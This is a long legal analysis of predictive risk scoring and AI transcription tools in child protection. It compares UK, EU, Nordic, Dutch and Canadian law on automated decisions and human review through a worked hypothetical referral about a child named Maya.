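The authority could rely on the third condition to check whether its scores were less accurate for some ethnic groups, but not to include Maya's ethnicity in her score. To rely on either of the other two conditions, it would need a written policy on how it complies with data protection principles, and it would have to show that using the data in this way was necessary. That would be difficult if a supervisor could read the teacher's report in five minutes.

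Shoosmiths suggest that controllers using special category data should consider whether meaningful human involvement before the decision is the safest course. It is probably the only practical course for child protection referrals.

### What a family can find out

If a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22C gives the family no right to information about it. Maya's mother can still use the general right of access in Article 15 of the UK GDPR to ask for the personal data the authority holds, including a risk score. Two exemptions in Schedule 3 to the Data Protection Act may limit the authority's answer.

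The social work exemption applies if disclosure would be likely to prejudice social work because it would probably cause serious harm to somebody's physical or mental health. A related provision protects information that a child gave expecting that her parent would not see it. The child abuse exemption covers information about whether a child has suffered abuse or may be at risk of it. If a parent asks for this information on the child's behalf, the authority can withhold it to the extent that disclosure would not be in the child's best interests. The child abuse exemption does not apply in Scotland.

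These exemptions protect children from danger. If Maya had told her teacher that her mother's boyfriend hit her, giving her mother the teacher's report could expose Maya to retaliation. But an authority can withhold only the information that meets the test. If the score also counted police visits to the previous tenant of the family's flat, the authority would have little reason to withhold that, and Maya's mother could ask for a correction.

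Both exemptions limit the right of access. Neither mentions Article 22C, so on their wording they would not excuse an authority from giving information about a solely automated decision. The authority could probably explain the main factors in the decision without repeating what Maya said.

Redden (2020), in *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare*, points out that families may not know that an agency has used their data in a predictive system. She also doubts that many people under investigation would feel able to challenge the result.

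### Hackney, Bristol and the case for prediction

Redden listed five English councils that were testing or using predictive analytics in child welfare: Thurrock, Newham, Tower Hamlets, Hackney and Bristol. The councils were interested partly because government funding had been cut. They hoped software would help them find families earlier and direct scarce services to those who needed them most. Developers said the tools would help social workers make decisions and would not overrule them.

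Hackney commissioned its Early Help Profiling System from a private company, Xantura. Redden reports that the company would not release details of its technology because it believed this could prejudice work with families and harm its commercial interests. Hackney dropped the system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits", according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*.

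Bristol developed its Think Family database in-house, combining records from the council, the police and other services. Analysts used it to estimate risks such as child sexual exploitation. *Algorithmic decision-making and predictive analytics in children’s social care*, a workshop summary from the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists a talk by the Bristol team as a case study in predicting harm. Bristol kept its database after Hackney abandoned its own system, but there is little public evidence on whether the predictions improved decisions.

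Tools that identify families before anyone has reported a concern raise an additional legal problem. Munro notes that English law lifts restrictions on sharing confidential information where there is concern that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. An authority that scores Maya after her teacher's report can usually draw on information it already has. Combining the health, police and housing records of every family in the area to decide whom to approach would be harder to justify.

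Predictive tools for referrals were probably never widespread. The *FoI Responses working paper* (2021), based on freedom of information requests to councils, found that they were uncommon, although many English councils used some form of "family tracker". It also found that councils could avoid or obscure questions about their predictive systems, so its findings may be incomplete.

### The 2020 trials

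What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, published the results of the most thorough public test in September 2020. Over 18 months, its researchers built models for four local authorities, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict, eight in total. One model, for example, was built to predict whether a child whose case the authority had closed would come back within 12 months and then need a child protection plan or care.

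The researchers used three to seven years of data and tested four designs. Some included text from social workers' reports, and some used only earlier cases to predict later ones, as a council would have to do in practice. Predicting eight outcomes with four designs would take 32 models, but CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) gives results for 24.

Before starting, the researchers decided that a model would succeed if its "average precision" exceeded 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model scores well on this measure if it finds the children who go on to have the outcome without flagging too many others. None of the models reached 0.65, which the researchers considered a low standard, below what they would recommend for real use.

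On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. To see what this could mean, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 children will have the outcome:

children correctly flagged = 50 × 0.2 = 10

all children flagged = 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25

children missed = 50 − 10 = 40

The model would be wrong about 55 children, the 40 it missed and the 15 it flagged by mistake. It would still be right about 94.5% of the children, because most of them would not have the outcome. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 95%. A council would therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's claim that a tool is "94% accurate". Ten of the 24 models passed 0.65 on a different measure, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because it mainly reflected children who were not at risk.

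Adding text from case files did not reliably improve the predictions. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, suggested that changes in staff, systems and ways of working made the text a less stable basis for predictions. Munro's earlier criticism of child protection data offers another explanation. A form may record only whether a parent uses illegal drugs, so a parent who occasionally smokes cannabis after the children are asleep is recorded the same way as one who injects heroin every day.

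The outcomes also depended on decisions by social workers and courts, so even a model that passed the test would have been predicting the authority's actions, which only partly reflect harm.

The researchers found no evidence that their models worked, and said that anyone who claimed otherwise should publish the performance of their own. They did not claim that machine learning could never work. They found that more cases might improve just over half of the models, but older data probably would not. Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, thought the idea might still be worth exploring as a way to help families before a crisis. Shafiq, the chief executive of Xantura, which sells such systems, also defended the approach in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*. Of 129 social workers who answered a poll for the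 study, 34% opposed any use of predictive analytics. The most popular use, finding families for early help, had the support of only 26%.

The results show why a human reviewer needs to know a tool's error rate. If a tool misses four in five children at risk, a "low" score is a poor reason to close a case that worries the child's teacher. A supervisor who did not know this could read the whole file and still give the score too much weight.

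### Checking a record that software drafted

Councils have adopted transcription and drafting tools much more readily than predictive ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the campaign group CARE, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools for social care.

For a study published in February 2026, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers who had used the tools, and senior staff who bought or evaluated them, in 17 authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). The fieldwork took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 and covered both adults' and children's services, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company.

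Many of the social workers interviewed said that AI transcription tools saved time. The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could let staff spend considerably more time with people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. The tools sometimes invent things, and CARE reports that official records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The institute called councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The study was based on interviews, so it can show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

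The interviews also showed that social workers accepted full responsibility for the documents but disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what a "human in the loop" should do (quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*). For example, one social worker might check each sentence against her notes, while another might only correct the names.

The public seems to expect a human to check AI-written notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,127 carers to read about manual notes, AI notes that a social worker had checked, or AI notes that nobody had checked. Slides on the website of CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, report that people were fairly happy with the AI notes if a human checked them, but strongly disliked it if nobody did. The experiment measured whether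 the process seemed fair, so it does not show how many mistakes a check would catch.

In law, checking a drafted record is usually different from overseeing a decision. Shoosmiths consider a similar case, in which a council officer reviews and corrects a model's outputs, and conclude that the rules on automated decisions may apply if the work concerns a decision about an individual. When a social worker corrects a note of her visit to Maya, she makes the record more accurate, as the UK GDPR requires, but nobody has yet decided what to do about Maya. Her check therefore cannot count as human involvement in a later decision to close the case.

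The distinction becomes less clear as the tools do more. Some now summarise files, write reports or support decisions, according to Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust*. If a tool added "low risk, no further action" to the end of the note, the social worker would have to assess that conclusion herself, not just correct the spelling and approve the document.

A summary can also weaken later human involvement. Suppose Maya's supervisor has full authority to decide but reads only a one-page summary of 300 pages of records. If the software left out an earlier bruise, the supervisor cannot take it into account. The social worker who wrote the original notes might spot the omission, but the supervisor probably would not. A local authority could reduce this risk by linking each statement in the summary to its source and requiring the supervisor to read the most important documents in full.

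### The regulator's 2023 inquiry and current guidance

The ICO has once examined councils' use of algorithms on a larger scale, in relation to welfare. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch had complained that councils had secretly given 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores. It also said that commercial algorithms had processed the data of 1.6 million people in social housing to predict who would not pay their rent, as Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils* reports.

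The ICO's inquiry covered 11 local authorities, several suppliers and the Department for Work and Pensions. In January 2023, the ICO's deputy commissioner reported no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants (Bonner, 2023, *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*). He understood that there was meaningful human involvement before any final decision on benefit entitlement. Many suppliers had said that their products were simple algorithms that reduced paperwork and did not use AI.

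This finding offers limited reassurance about child protection. Bonner's conclusion about human involvement concerned benefits and did not mention housing decisions. According to the ICO's *Inquiry closure record*, officials relied on suppliers' and authorities' responses to their enquiries. These responses could show what procedures councils had, but officials would have needed to observe staff or examine a sample of cases to find out whether reviewers ever disagreed with the software. The ICO used no regulatory powers and left each authority to judge whether it needed such a system.

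Government guidance for councils that build their own tools is more specific to children's services. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) has chapters on data quality, bias, testing, oversight, procurement and involving people in the design. It is advisory and creates no new rights for families. Social workers in England must also follow the professional standards of their regulator, Social Work England, which require them to keep accurate records and document how they reach decisions. A social worker who accepted a risk score but could not explain why could therefore face questions about her own practice as well as her employer's.

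A bill in the House of Lords would have gone further by requiring public authorities to publish a risk assessment before using an AI system and to make sure that final decision-makers could challenge its output. Shoosmiths thought in January 2026 that the bill was unlikely to progress without government support.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 requires a multi-agency child protection team in every local authority area in England. The teams will include an expert "lead child protection practitioner", under regulations expected to take effect in 2027, according to the *Lead Child Protection Practitioner Standards*. This could make it easier to identify the person who is responsible for a decision and has the experience to question a predictive tool's score. The Act also creates a duty to share information, which was due to start in September 2026, according to the Department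 for Education's *Improving help and child protection*. Authorities may then have more data from schools, doctors and the police to put into a predictive tool, but the duty does not give them the power to let software decide what to do with information about a child.

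## Child protection authorities in EU member states

The GDPR and the AI Act apply throughout the EU, but each member state decides who investigates reports about children and how much of that work officials may delegate. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an authority may normally use software alone to make significant decisions about families only if a national law authorises this and includes safeguards. Germany, Finland and Sweden have general laws on automated administrative decisions, but none is a secure basis for deciding what happens to a child on a risk score alone.

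### National laws on automated decisions

**Germany** has separate rules for general administration and for social services. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. The section does not cover youth welfare offices, which follow the Social Code. If it did, it would rule out full automation of most child protection decisions.

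Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code is more flexible, permitting a fully automated administrative act if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the person provides that the automated procedure would miss.

Section 31a covers only administrative acts, which are formal decisions with a direct legal effect outside the authority. An internal decision to close a report is not usually one of them, so a youth welfare office could not usually rely on the section to automate it, even though the section does not mention discretion. Section 8a of Book VIII is a greater obstacle because it requires several professionals to assess the danger together when an office learns of weighty signs that a child is at risk. They could consult a risk score about Maya, but it could not replace their assessment.

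**Finland** has allowed automated administrative decisions under section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act since May 2023. An authority may use them if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must apply rules that people have prepared in advance, so a model that derives its criteria from past cases cannot make the decision. The person affected must also be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision.

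These conditions suit decisions about a benefit with a fixed income limit, but not a decision about whether a bruise and two weeks of hunger mean that a child needs protection.

**Sweden** has the most permissive wording. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, provides that an authority can make decisions automatically, and does not exclude discretionary decisions. The 2022 amendments to the Local Government Act gave municipalities, which run social services, more scope to automate decisions.

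However, section 28 contains no safeguards of its own. Sweden can rely on its general rules on hearings, reasons and appeals, but after *SCHUFA* a court might still find the authorisation too general, particularly for decisions that use health data. Swedish law also requires people to make the most serious decisions. Elected members of the local social welfare committee decide whether to apply for compulsory care, and an administrative court decides whether to order it.

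### What Nordic authorities have tried

Nordic authorities have mostly experimented with software that advises staff. In 2018, Gladsaxe, a municipality on the outskirts of Copenhagen, had a model ready that was meant to find vulnerable children before they showed symptoms, as Fast Lappalainen explains in *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence*. The model combined data from nine public sources, including job centre, dental and daycare records. It gave 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for a parent's unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment.

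When Gladsaxe's model flagged a child, a specialist would make a preliminary assessment and could offer the family help. If the family declined, the municipality would take no further action. Gladsaxe could have argued that Article 22 did not apply, because a human assessed each flagged case and the help was voluntary. But it still needed a legal basis for combining the records of families about whom nobody had raised a concern. It asked the Danish data protection authority for an exemption from the data protection rules, and the authority refused.

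The model also had a relatively high error rate, mainly because it had too little historical data. After the newspaper *Politiken* reported on the project, critics condemned the project as mass surveillance of families. The Danish government nevertheless proposed a law to let municipalities combine data about families with children, but later withdrew it. Gladsaxe had planned to extend the model to all its families but never did.

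A later Danish tool, Decision Support, scored only children about whom a municipality had already received a report. Researchers from Aarhus University and VIA University College developed it, and caseworkers in Silkeborg and Hjørring took part in trials around 2020. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 10, and the caseworker decided what to do.

In 2024 Michael Rosholm and colleagues published a study of similar models, based on nearly 200,000 Danish reports from 2016 and 2017. Their best model was good at ranking children by how likely the authorities were to remove them from home. This is evidence that administrative records contain relevant information, but a removal is an official decision, which measures harm only indirectly.

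The same year, Therese Moreno Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara published an audit of Decision Support. They found that its data contained information about the outcome it was supposed to predict, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. They also found inconsistent scores and age discrimination against the youngest children, and strongly advised municipalities not to use such algorithms. There appears to be no public record of a Danish municipality adopting the tool permanently.

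In 2020, the Swedish municipality of Norrtälje introduced a tool that analyses text instead of adding up risk factors. Reports about children had risen by 50% between 2014 and 2018, and social services needed help handling them. The software compares the words in a new report with those in earlier reports and recommends whether to open an investigation. A child welfare officer then decides what to do with the recommendation.

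The model could be biased even though the software filtered out personal details first. The supplier, 2021.AI, said this filtering meant that the model could not be biased towards a name, gender or age. But a report can reveal that a family is poor without naming anyone, and the model learns from past decisions that may themselves have been unfair. Fast Lappalainen points out that if officials are quicker to investigate single parents in poor housing, a model would learn to treat single parenthood and poor housing as warning signs.

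In an experiment in 2017 and 2018, the Finnish city of Espoo and the IT company Tieto used software to analyse records of about 520,000 people who had lived in the city between 2002 and 2016. The records covered some 37 million contacts with health, social and other services. They found about 280 factors that tended to come before a child needed child welfare services. Espoo hoped to learn how to offer help earlier, and did not use the results to flag individual families.

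The experiment therefore involved no decisions under Article 22. Espoo would have needed a much firmer legal basis to apply the 280 factors to named children. Finland has since moved responsibility for child welfare from most municipalities to regional authorities, so Espoo no longer runs the service.

### Whether predicting harm to a child is high-risk

Officials made the final decisions in Gladsaxe, Norrtälje and the Decision Support trials. Such tools could still be high-risk under the AI Act, because their classification depends on their intended purpose. It is less clear whether Annex III, the Act's exhaustive list of high-risk uses, includes that purpose.

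The entry in Annex III of the AI Act closest to child protection is point 5(a). It covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not mention investigations into families, and none of the European Commission's published examples for this entry concerns child protection.

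The argument that point 5(a) covers a child's risk score depends first on the meaning of "services". In its draft guidelines, the European Commission includes social services such as social assistance, housing support and childcare, as well as services that people receive without applying for them. In one example, a local authority uses AI to prioritise eligible people for a limited number of home-care hours. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk because it influences access to care. A score that decides which families see a support worker first would be hard to distinguish from this tool.

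Another example is software that flags applications for sickness benefits for a human to investigate for possible fraud. The software is high-risk even though the human decides whether there was any fraud, because a flag can delay or endanger the benefit. A "high" score that leads a social worker to investigate Maya's family is similar.

The argument against applying point 5(a) is that an investigation is not a service for which Maya's mother is "eligible". In the sickness benefit example, the investigation determines whether the applicant gets a payment. If Maya's score only helps the authority decide whether to investigate suspected abuse, no benefit depends on it. Annex III also lists law enforcement, migration and the courts separately, which suggests that point 5(a) does not cover every use of official power. A provider could add that the Commission excludes tools that only identify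 people who need preventive care, as long as the results do not influence anyone's access to that care.

The stronger argument seems to be that most screening tools are high-risk under the AI Act, because child protection authorities usually investigate families and arrange help for them through the same process. If a low score means that nobody assesses a child, the child may lose the chance of support as well as protection. High-risk status is much less certain for a tool that only predicts abuse in order to start compulsory measures and has no effect on services. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question, though the Commission can add uses to Annex III if they meet the Act's conditions.

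Other entries cover some tools used in child protection:

| Entry in Annex III | When it could apply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(d), emergency calls | Software ranks urgent calls to a child protection hotline that can send first responders | Ordinary written reports are not emergency calls |
| 6(a), risk of becoming a victim of crime | The police, or an agency acting for them, assess a child's risk of becoming a victim of abuse | The entry covers only law enforcement work |
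| 8(a), assistance to courts | A court appoints social services to write a report, and software helps interpret the facts | The entry excludes software used by a party to the case |

Whether point 6(a) covers a tool can depend on who uses it. The European Commission gives the example of a police tool that uses social services records to predict the risk to a possible victim of domestic violence. A child welfare agency could use the same model to predict the same harm, but point 6(a) would probably not apply because the agency's work is usually administrative. The dangers would be much the same in both cases. The Commission mentions stigma and increased surveillance if a tool exaggerates the risk, and a lack of protection if it underestimates it.

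Profiling rules out the exemption for minor tasks, but that exemption matters only if the tool's purpose is already on the list of high-risk uses. A provider could therefore accept that its model profiles children and still argue that the model is not high-risk because its purpose is not listed.

Drafting tools are easier to classify. The Commission says software that summarises a case handler's conversation with a person applying for a service can qualify for the exemption if the case handler was present and can check the summary. A tool that writes up a social worker's visit to Maya would probably qualify on the same reasoning, unless it also recommended what to do about her.

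An authority that treats its screening tool as outside Annex III of the EU AI Act would avoid the oversight duties in Article 26, and a parent affected by a decision based on the tool would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. A cautious authority would treat the tool as high-risk. The duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027, so an authority buying a tool now could require compliance with them in the contract.

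A points system like Gladsaxe's might also come close to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. Gladsaxe could have argued that an offer of voluntary help is not unfavourable treatment. That argument would be much weaker if missed dental appointments helped to trigger a compulsory investigation.

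### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. It often demanded a full year's benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing document, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the administration used a model to give applications a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why the model had selected those applications. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary inquiry described the parents' treatment as an unprecedented injustice, and the government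 resigned a month later.

The model was only one cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents on suspicion of fraud, and for years the highest administrative court accepted the practice of reclaiming the full benefit.

Some of the affected families also had children placed in care. Statistics Netherlands found that 1,675 children of affected parents had spent time in care between 2015 and 2021. The total later passed 2,000, partly because the government recognised more parents as victims.

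Child protection organisations requested these placements, and juvenile court judges generally had to authorise them. No algorithm ordered the placements, and the figures do not show how many of the children would have entered care without the scandal.

Statistics Netherlands examined that question in November 2022. Affected families had experienced child protection measures more often than Dutch families in general. But when Statistics Netherlands compared them with families in similar circumstances, it found no evidence that the scandal had made such measures more likely. This result is an average across many families, so it cannot rule out an effect on particular ones. A commission chaired by Mariëtte Hamer later studied the experiences of affected families and concluded that the scandal had contributed to some placements.

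These findings are compatible. Debt can cause an eviction, a separation or a parent's breakdown, and any of these can lead to a report about a child. The social worker who receives the report may not know that a public authority caused the debt. If the tax administration had wrongly accused Maya's mother of fraud, a social worker could take her rent arrears as evidence that she was unable to manage, and the arrears would also raise any risk score that used housing records.

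Human review of the benefit decision might have prevented the debt, but a review by the child protection authority would come too late. The social worker would still need to ask how the debt arose before treating it as a sign of neglect.

### SyRI and the right to private and family life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, protects the right to respect for private and family life. An authority may interfere with this right only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim, such as protecting a child. The right applies whether an official or software makes the decision. The Convention also requires states to protect children from serious abuse, so an authority cannot comply simply by intervening less.

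The District Court of The Hague applied Article 8 on 5 February 2020 to SyRI, a risk-scoring system meant to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes how the system worked. Several public bodies would propose a project in a particular neighbourhood, and the responsible minister would decide whether to approve it. SyRI then combined up to 17 types of data, including health, financial, education and employment data. It replaced people's names with codes and applied a risk model.

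Before issuing any risk reports, the ministry analysed the cases that the model had flagged. The relevant authority then investigated possible fraud. Humans were therefore involved both before and after each report.

A group of civil society organisations challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and the court held that it violated Article 8. The government had kept the risk model, its indicators and its thresholds secret, even from the court. Unless an investigation followed, people did not learn that SyRI had used their data. The authorities had used the system only in what they called "problem" neighbourhoods. The court did not consider this disproportionate in itself, but it saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. Without more transparency and stronger safeguards, nobody could check whether it did.

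The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though the report led only to an investigation. It left open whether the report was also an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it did not have to decide whether the human involvement was meaningful. Avoiding that second question is the main advantage of Article 8 of the ECHR when a human formally decides. An authority interferes with a family's private life as soon as it combines their records to look for signs of wrongdoing, and a social worker's careful review afterwards does not undo that interference.

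The organisations also did not have to prove that a score had determined the outcome of anyone's case. Families in contact with child protection authorities would rarely have the evidence to prove that.

The judgment has limited value as a precedent because it is the decision of one district court, and Appelman and colleagues question part of its reasoning. The court used the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to decide what was "necessary" under Article 8, although the GDPR and the Convention belong to separate legal systems. Appelman and colleagues point out that the court could have applied the GDPR directly. They also describe the Dutch government's next proposal for sharing data as arguably more invasive than SyRI.

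The reasoning would still be a serious problem for a system like Gladsaxe's, which searched the records of ordinary families. Protecting children is more important than detecting benefit fraud and could justify more intrusion, but not obviously secret indicators. An authority is in a stronger position once Maya's teacher has reported a bruise, because it has a specific reason to look at her family's records.

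Article 8 also gives parents procedural rights if an authority wants to remove their child. In *T.P. and K.M. v United Kingdom* (2001), a local authority removed a four-year-old girl after she named her abuser in a recorded interview. Staff assumed that she meant her mother's partner, but she was talking about another man with the same first name. The mother did not see the interview for almost a year, and the mistake came to light only when the mother's lawyers obtained the transcript. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 because the authority had not promptly asked a court to decide whether the mother could see the material.

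A risk score can hide the same kind of mistake. Suppose Maya's score was high because a database had confused her mother's partner with a violent man of the same name. If the authority relied on the score when it applied to remove Maya, her mother could argue that the court should decide whether she may see how the authority calculated it. The court could still withhold anything Maya had said in confidence. Her mother could make this argument even if a social worker had read the whole file and the score played only a minor part in the decision.

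## One child protection referral under the three legal systems

Suppose that a child welfare agency receives 10,000 referrals a year and uses software to give each one a risk score. The software draws on health, school and police records but does not analyse the referral itself. A teacher refers a pupil named Maya, reporting that she has a bruise and is hungry. Her referral is among the 2,000 with the lowest scores because she rarely misses school, the police have no record of her family, and her mother's depression adds only a few points. The bruise and hunger do not affect the score because they appear only in the teacher's report.

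The agency could use the scores in four ways:

- **Design A:** the software closes the 2,000 lowest-scored referrals.
- **Design B:** the software does the same, but staff first read a random 5% of the 2,000, which is 100 files.
- **Design C:** a social worker reads each of the 2,000 files before the closure takes effect and can reopen it.
- **Design D:** the software closes nothing and only sets the order in which staff read referrals.

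The cost of design C depends on how long the social worker spends on each file:

2,000 files × 15 minutes = 500 hours

2,000 files × 1 minute ≈ 33 hours

The careful version takes a third of a full-time post of about 1,500 working hours a year, while the quick version takes less than a week.

The table gives the likely answers under the law in December 2026. "Access" means the general right to see one's own records, with exceptions that protect children.

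| Question | A and B: unread files | C: 15 minutes a file | C: one minute a file | D: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated in the EU? | Yes | No, unless the score is decisive | Probably | The ranking is |
| Solely automated in England and Quebec? | Yes | Probably not | Probably | The ranking is |
| Significant in the EU and England? | Probably | Probably | Probably | If the wait is long |
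| Permitted in the EU? | Only if a law authorises it | Yes, unless the score is decisive | Probably only if a law authorises it | Yes, if the wait is short |
| Permitted in England? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the wait is short |
| Permitted in Quebec? | No, because authorised staff must decide | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if staff read every referral in time |
| Permitted in Ontario? | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, if staff read every referral in time |
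| What the family can demand in the EU | Explanation, plus human intervention under any authorising law | Access | Probably the same as for A | Access, and probably the same as for A after a long wait |
| What the family can demand in England | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the closure | Access, and a right to object to the scoring | Probably the same as for A | Same as for C at 15 minutes, and probably the same as for A after a long wait |
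| What the family can demand in Quebec | Notice, reasons and a chance to address a reviewer | Access | Probably the same as for A | Possibly the same as for A |
| What the family can demand in Ontario | Access, and a complaint if the agency gives no reasons | Same as for A | Same as for A | Same as for A |
| Allowed in a federal department? | Only at impact levels I and II | Yes | Doubtful at levels III and IV | Yes, if an officer makes each final decision |

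In Quebec, any effect on the person is enough, whether or not it is significant. In Ontario, no rule now in force depends on whether a decision is significant or solely automated.

### Closing referrals that nobody has read

Design A is the clearest case in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids it unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The score uses health records, so the agency would also need a substantial public interest, because it could hardly rely on the family's consent. The general laws on automated decisions in Germany, Finland and Sweden are not a secure basis for closing a report about a child.

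The answer for England is less certain because the score uses health data, so the closure must be "required or authorised by law". The ICO still accepts in its March 2026 draft that a general statutory power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. An agency could argue that it meets this test because it has too few staff to read everything.

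But the agency must also show that automation is necessary for its public task. According to the ICO, greater speed and consistency are not enough on their own, and the public task basis does not apply if the body could reasonably do the work in a less intrusive way. A supervisor can often decide on a referral from the teacher's report alone, without combining a family's health and police records. This weakens the argument that a social worker who reads the same records as the automated system intrudes just as much. The agency would also find it hard to argue that a third of one post is an unreasonable cost for reading 2,000 reports about children.

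Whether closure is significant depends on the child. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 low-scored referrals concern children who need help, and the other children need nothing from the agency. Closure seriously affects the 40, but the agency does not know who they are. The ICO advises controllers to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they can confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. An English agency should therefore treat all 2,000 closures as significant.

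The agency would have to write to 2,000 families, without being asked, to tell them that software had closed a referral about them and why. Some of those letters would go to parents who were harming their child and did not know anyone had reported it. If one family in ten challenged the closure, staff would have to read 200 files anyway.

Under Design B, there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody reads Maya's file. If a staff member who has the authority to keep the case open reads it properly before closure, that decision has meaningful human involvement. The other 1,900 closures are solely automated, and the ICO expressly rejects spot checks for this reason. The EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses of data but recommends more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high, as it is here.

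The sample is still useful for checking the software, although it can mislead:

children who need help in the sample = 40 × 0.05 = 2 on average

children who need help among the unread files = 40 − 2 = 38 on average

chance that the sample contains none of the 40 ≈ 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

About one year in eight, managers would find no mistakes in the sample and might conclude that the software was safe.

Quebec's privacy law would allow designs A and B, but under the Youth Protection Act only the director and authorised staff may decide whether to accept a report.

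In Ontario, no rule on AI forbids automatic closure. A parent could argue that the children's aid society had not used its own judgment, but courts expect only limited procedural fairness at this early stage. Any future AI regulations could accept the sampling in design B as sufficient oversight.

### The same review at fifteen minutes and at one minute

The agency's written procedure for design C might be a single sentence: "A social worker reads each low-scored referral and may reopen it." In January, social workers spend 15 minutes on each file and reopen 8.5% of them. By October, two colleagues have left, and the remaining staff spend a minute on each file and reopen 0.3%. Over a full year, those rates would produce these results:

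15 minutes: 170 files reopened, so staff agree with the software in 1,830 ÷ 2,000 = 91.5% of cases

One minute: 6 files reopened, so staff agree with the software in 1,994 ÷ 2,000 = 99.7% of cases

Nobody has changed the procedure, but by October the closures are probably solely automated.

The January review resembles an example that the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats as meaningful. In that example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides who progresses. Maya's social worker likewise has the teacher's report, which the software did not use. Having that report would also help the agency under guidance from the Dutch regulator, which expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper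 on meaningful human intervention*.

In October the social worker has the same documents but can read only about half a page of them. No EU, UK or Quebec rule sets a minimum review time, and the ICO does not list time among its criteria for meaningful involvement. But a reviewer can't take the relevant facts into account if she has no time to read them. The law firm DLA Piper says a person needs time, authority, competence, independence and information to exercise meaningful judgment. One minute might be enough to review a two-line referral that only asks about a playgroup, but it is not enough for Maya's.

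The rate of agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose experienced social workers read the same 2,000 files without seeing the scores, and reopen 180. The January reviewers reopen close to that number, so the score seems to have little influence on them. The October reviewers reopen 174 fewer. Haste and the score may each explain some of that difference, but either way the review does little for the children.

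If the experienced social workers had reopened only 6 files, an agreement rate of 99.7% could mean that the software was accurate. A one-minute review would still not be meaningful, because the reviewers would not have considered each case.

EU and English law could give different results if staff spent 15 minutes on each file but still reopened only 6, perhaps because they feared blame for overruling the software. Under *SCHUFA*, a score that largely determines the outcome can itself be a prohibited decision, however long staff spend on the review. The English rules focus on the final decision, so the agency could argue that a qualified person had read the file and reached her own conclusion. In Quebec, the result would depend on whether the social worker's review had a real effect on the outcome, and an agency could cite the 6 reopened files as some evidence that it did.

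The agency's own records could settle some of these disputes. The ICO recommends recording how a human was involved in each decision. If the case management system shows that one social worker approved 55 closures in an hour, the agency will struggle to prove that she considered them properly.

The time spent on human review does not affect the software's classification under the EU AI Act. In one example from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an employer's software assigns job applicants a risk category, and those labelled "high risk" may drop down the list or off it before anyone reads their file. Although human review is formally part of the process, the Commission treats the software as high-risk because in practice the software heavily influences who progresses.

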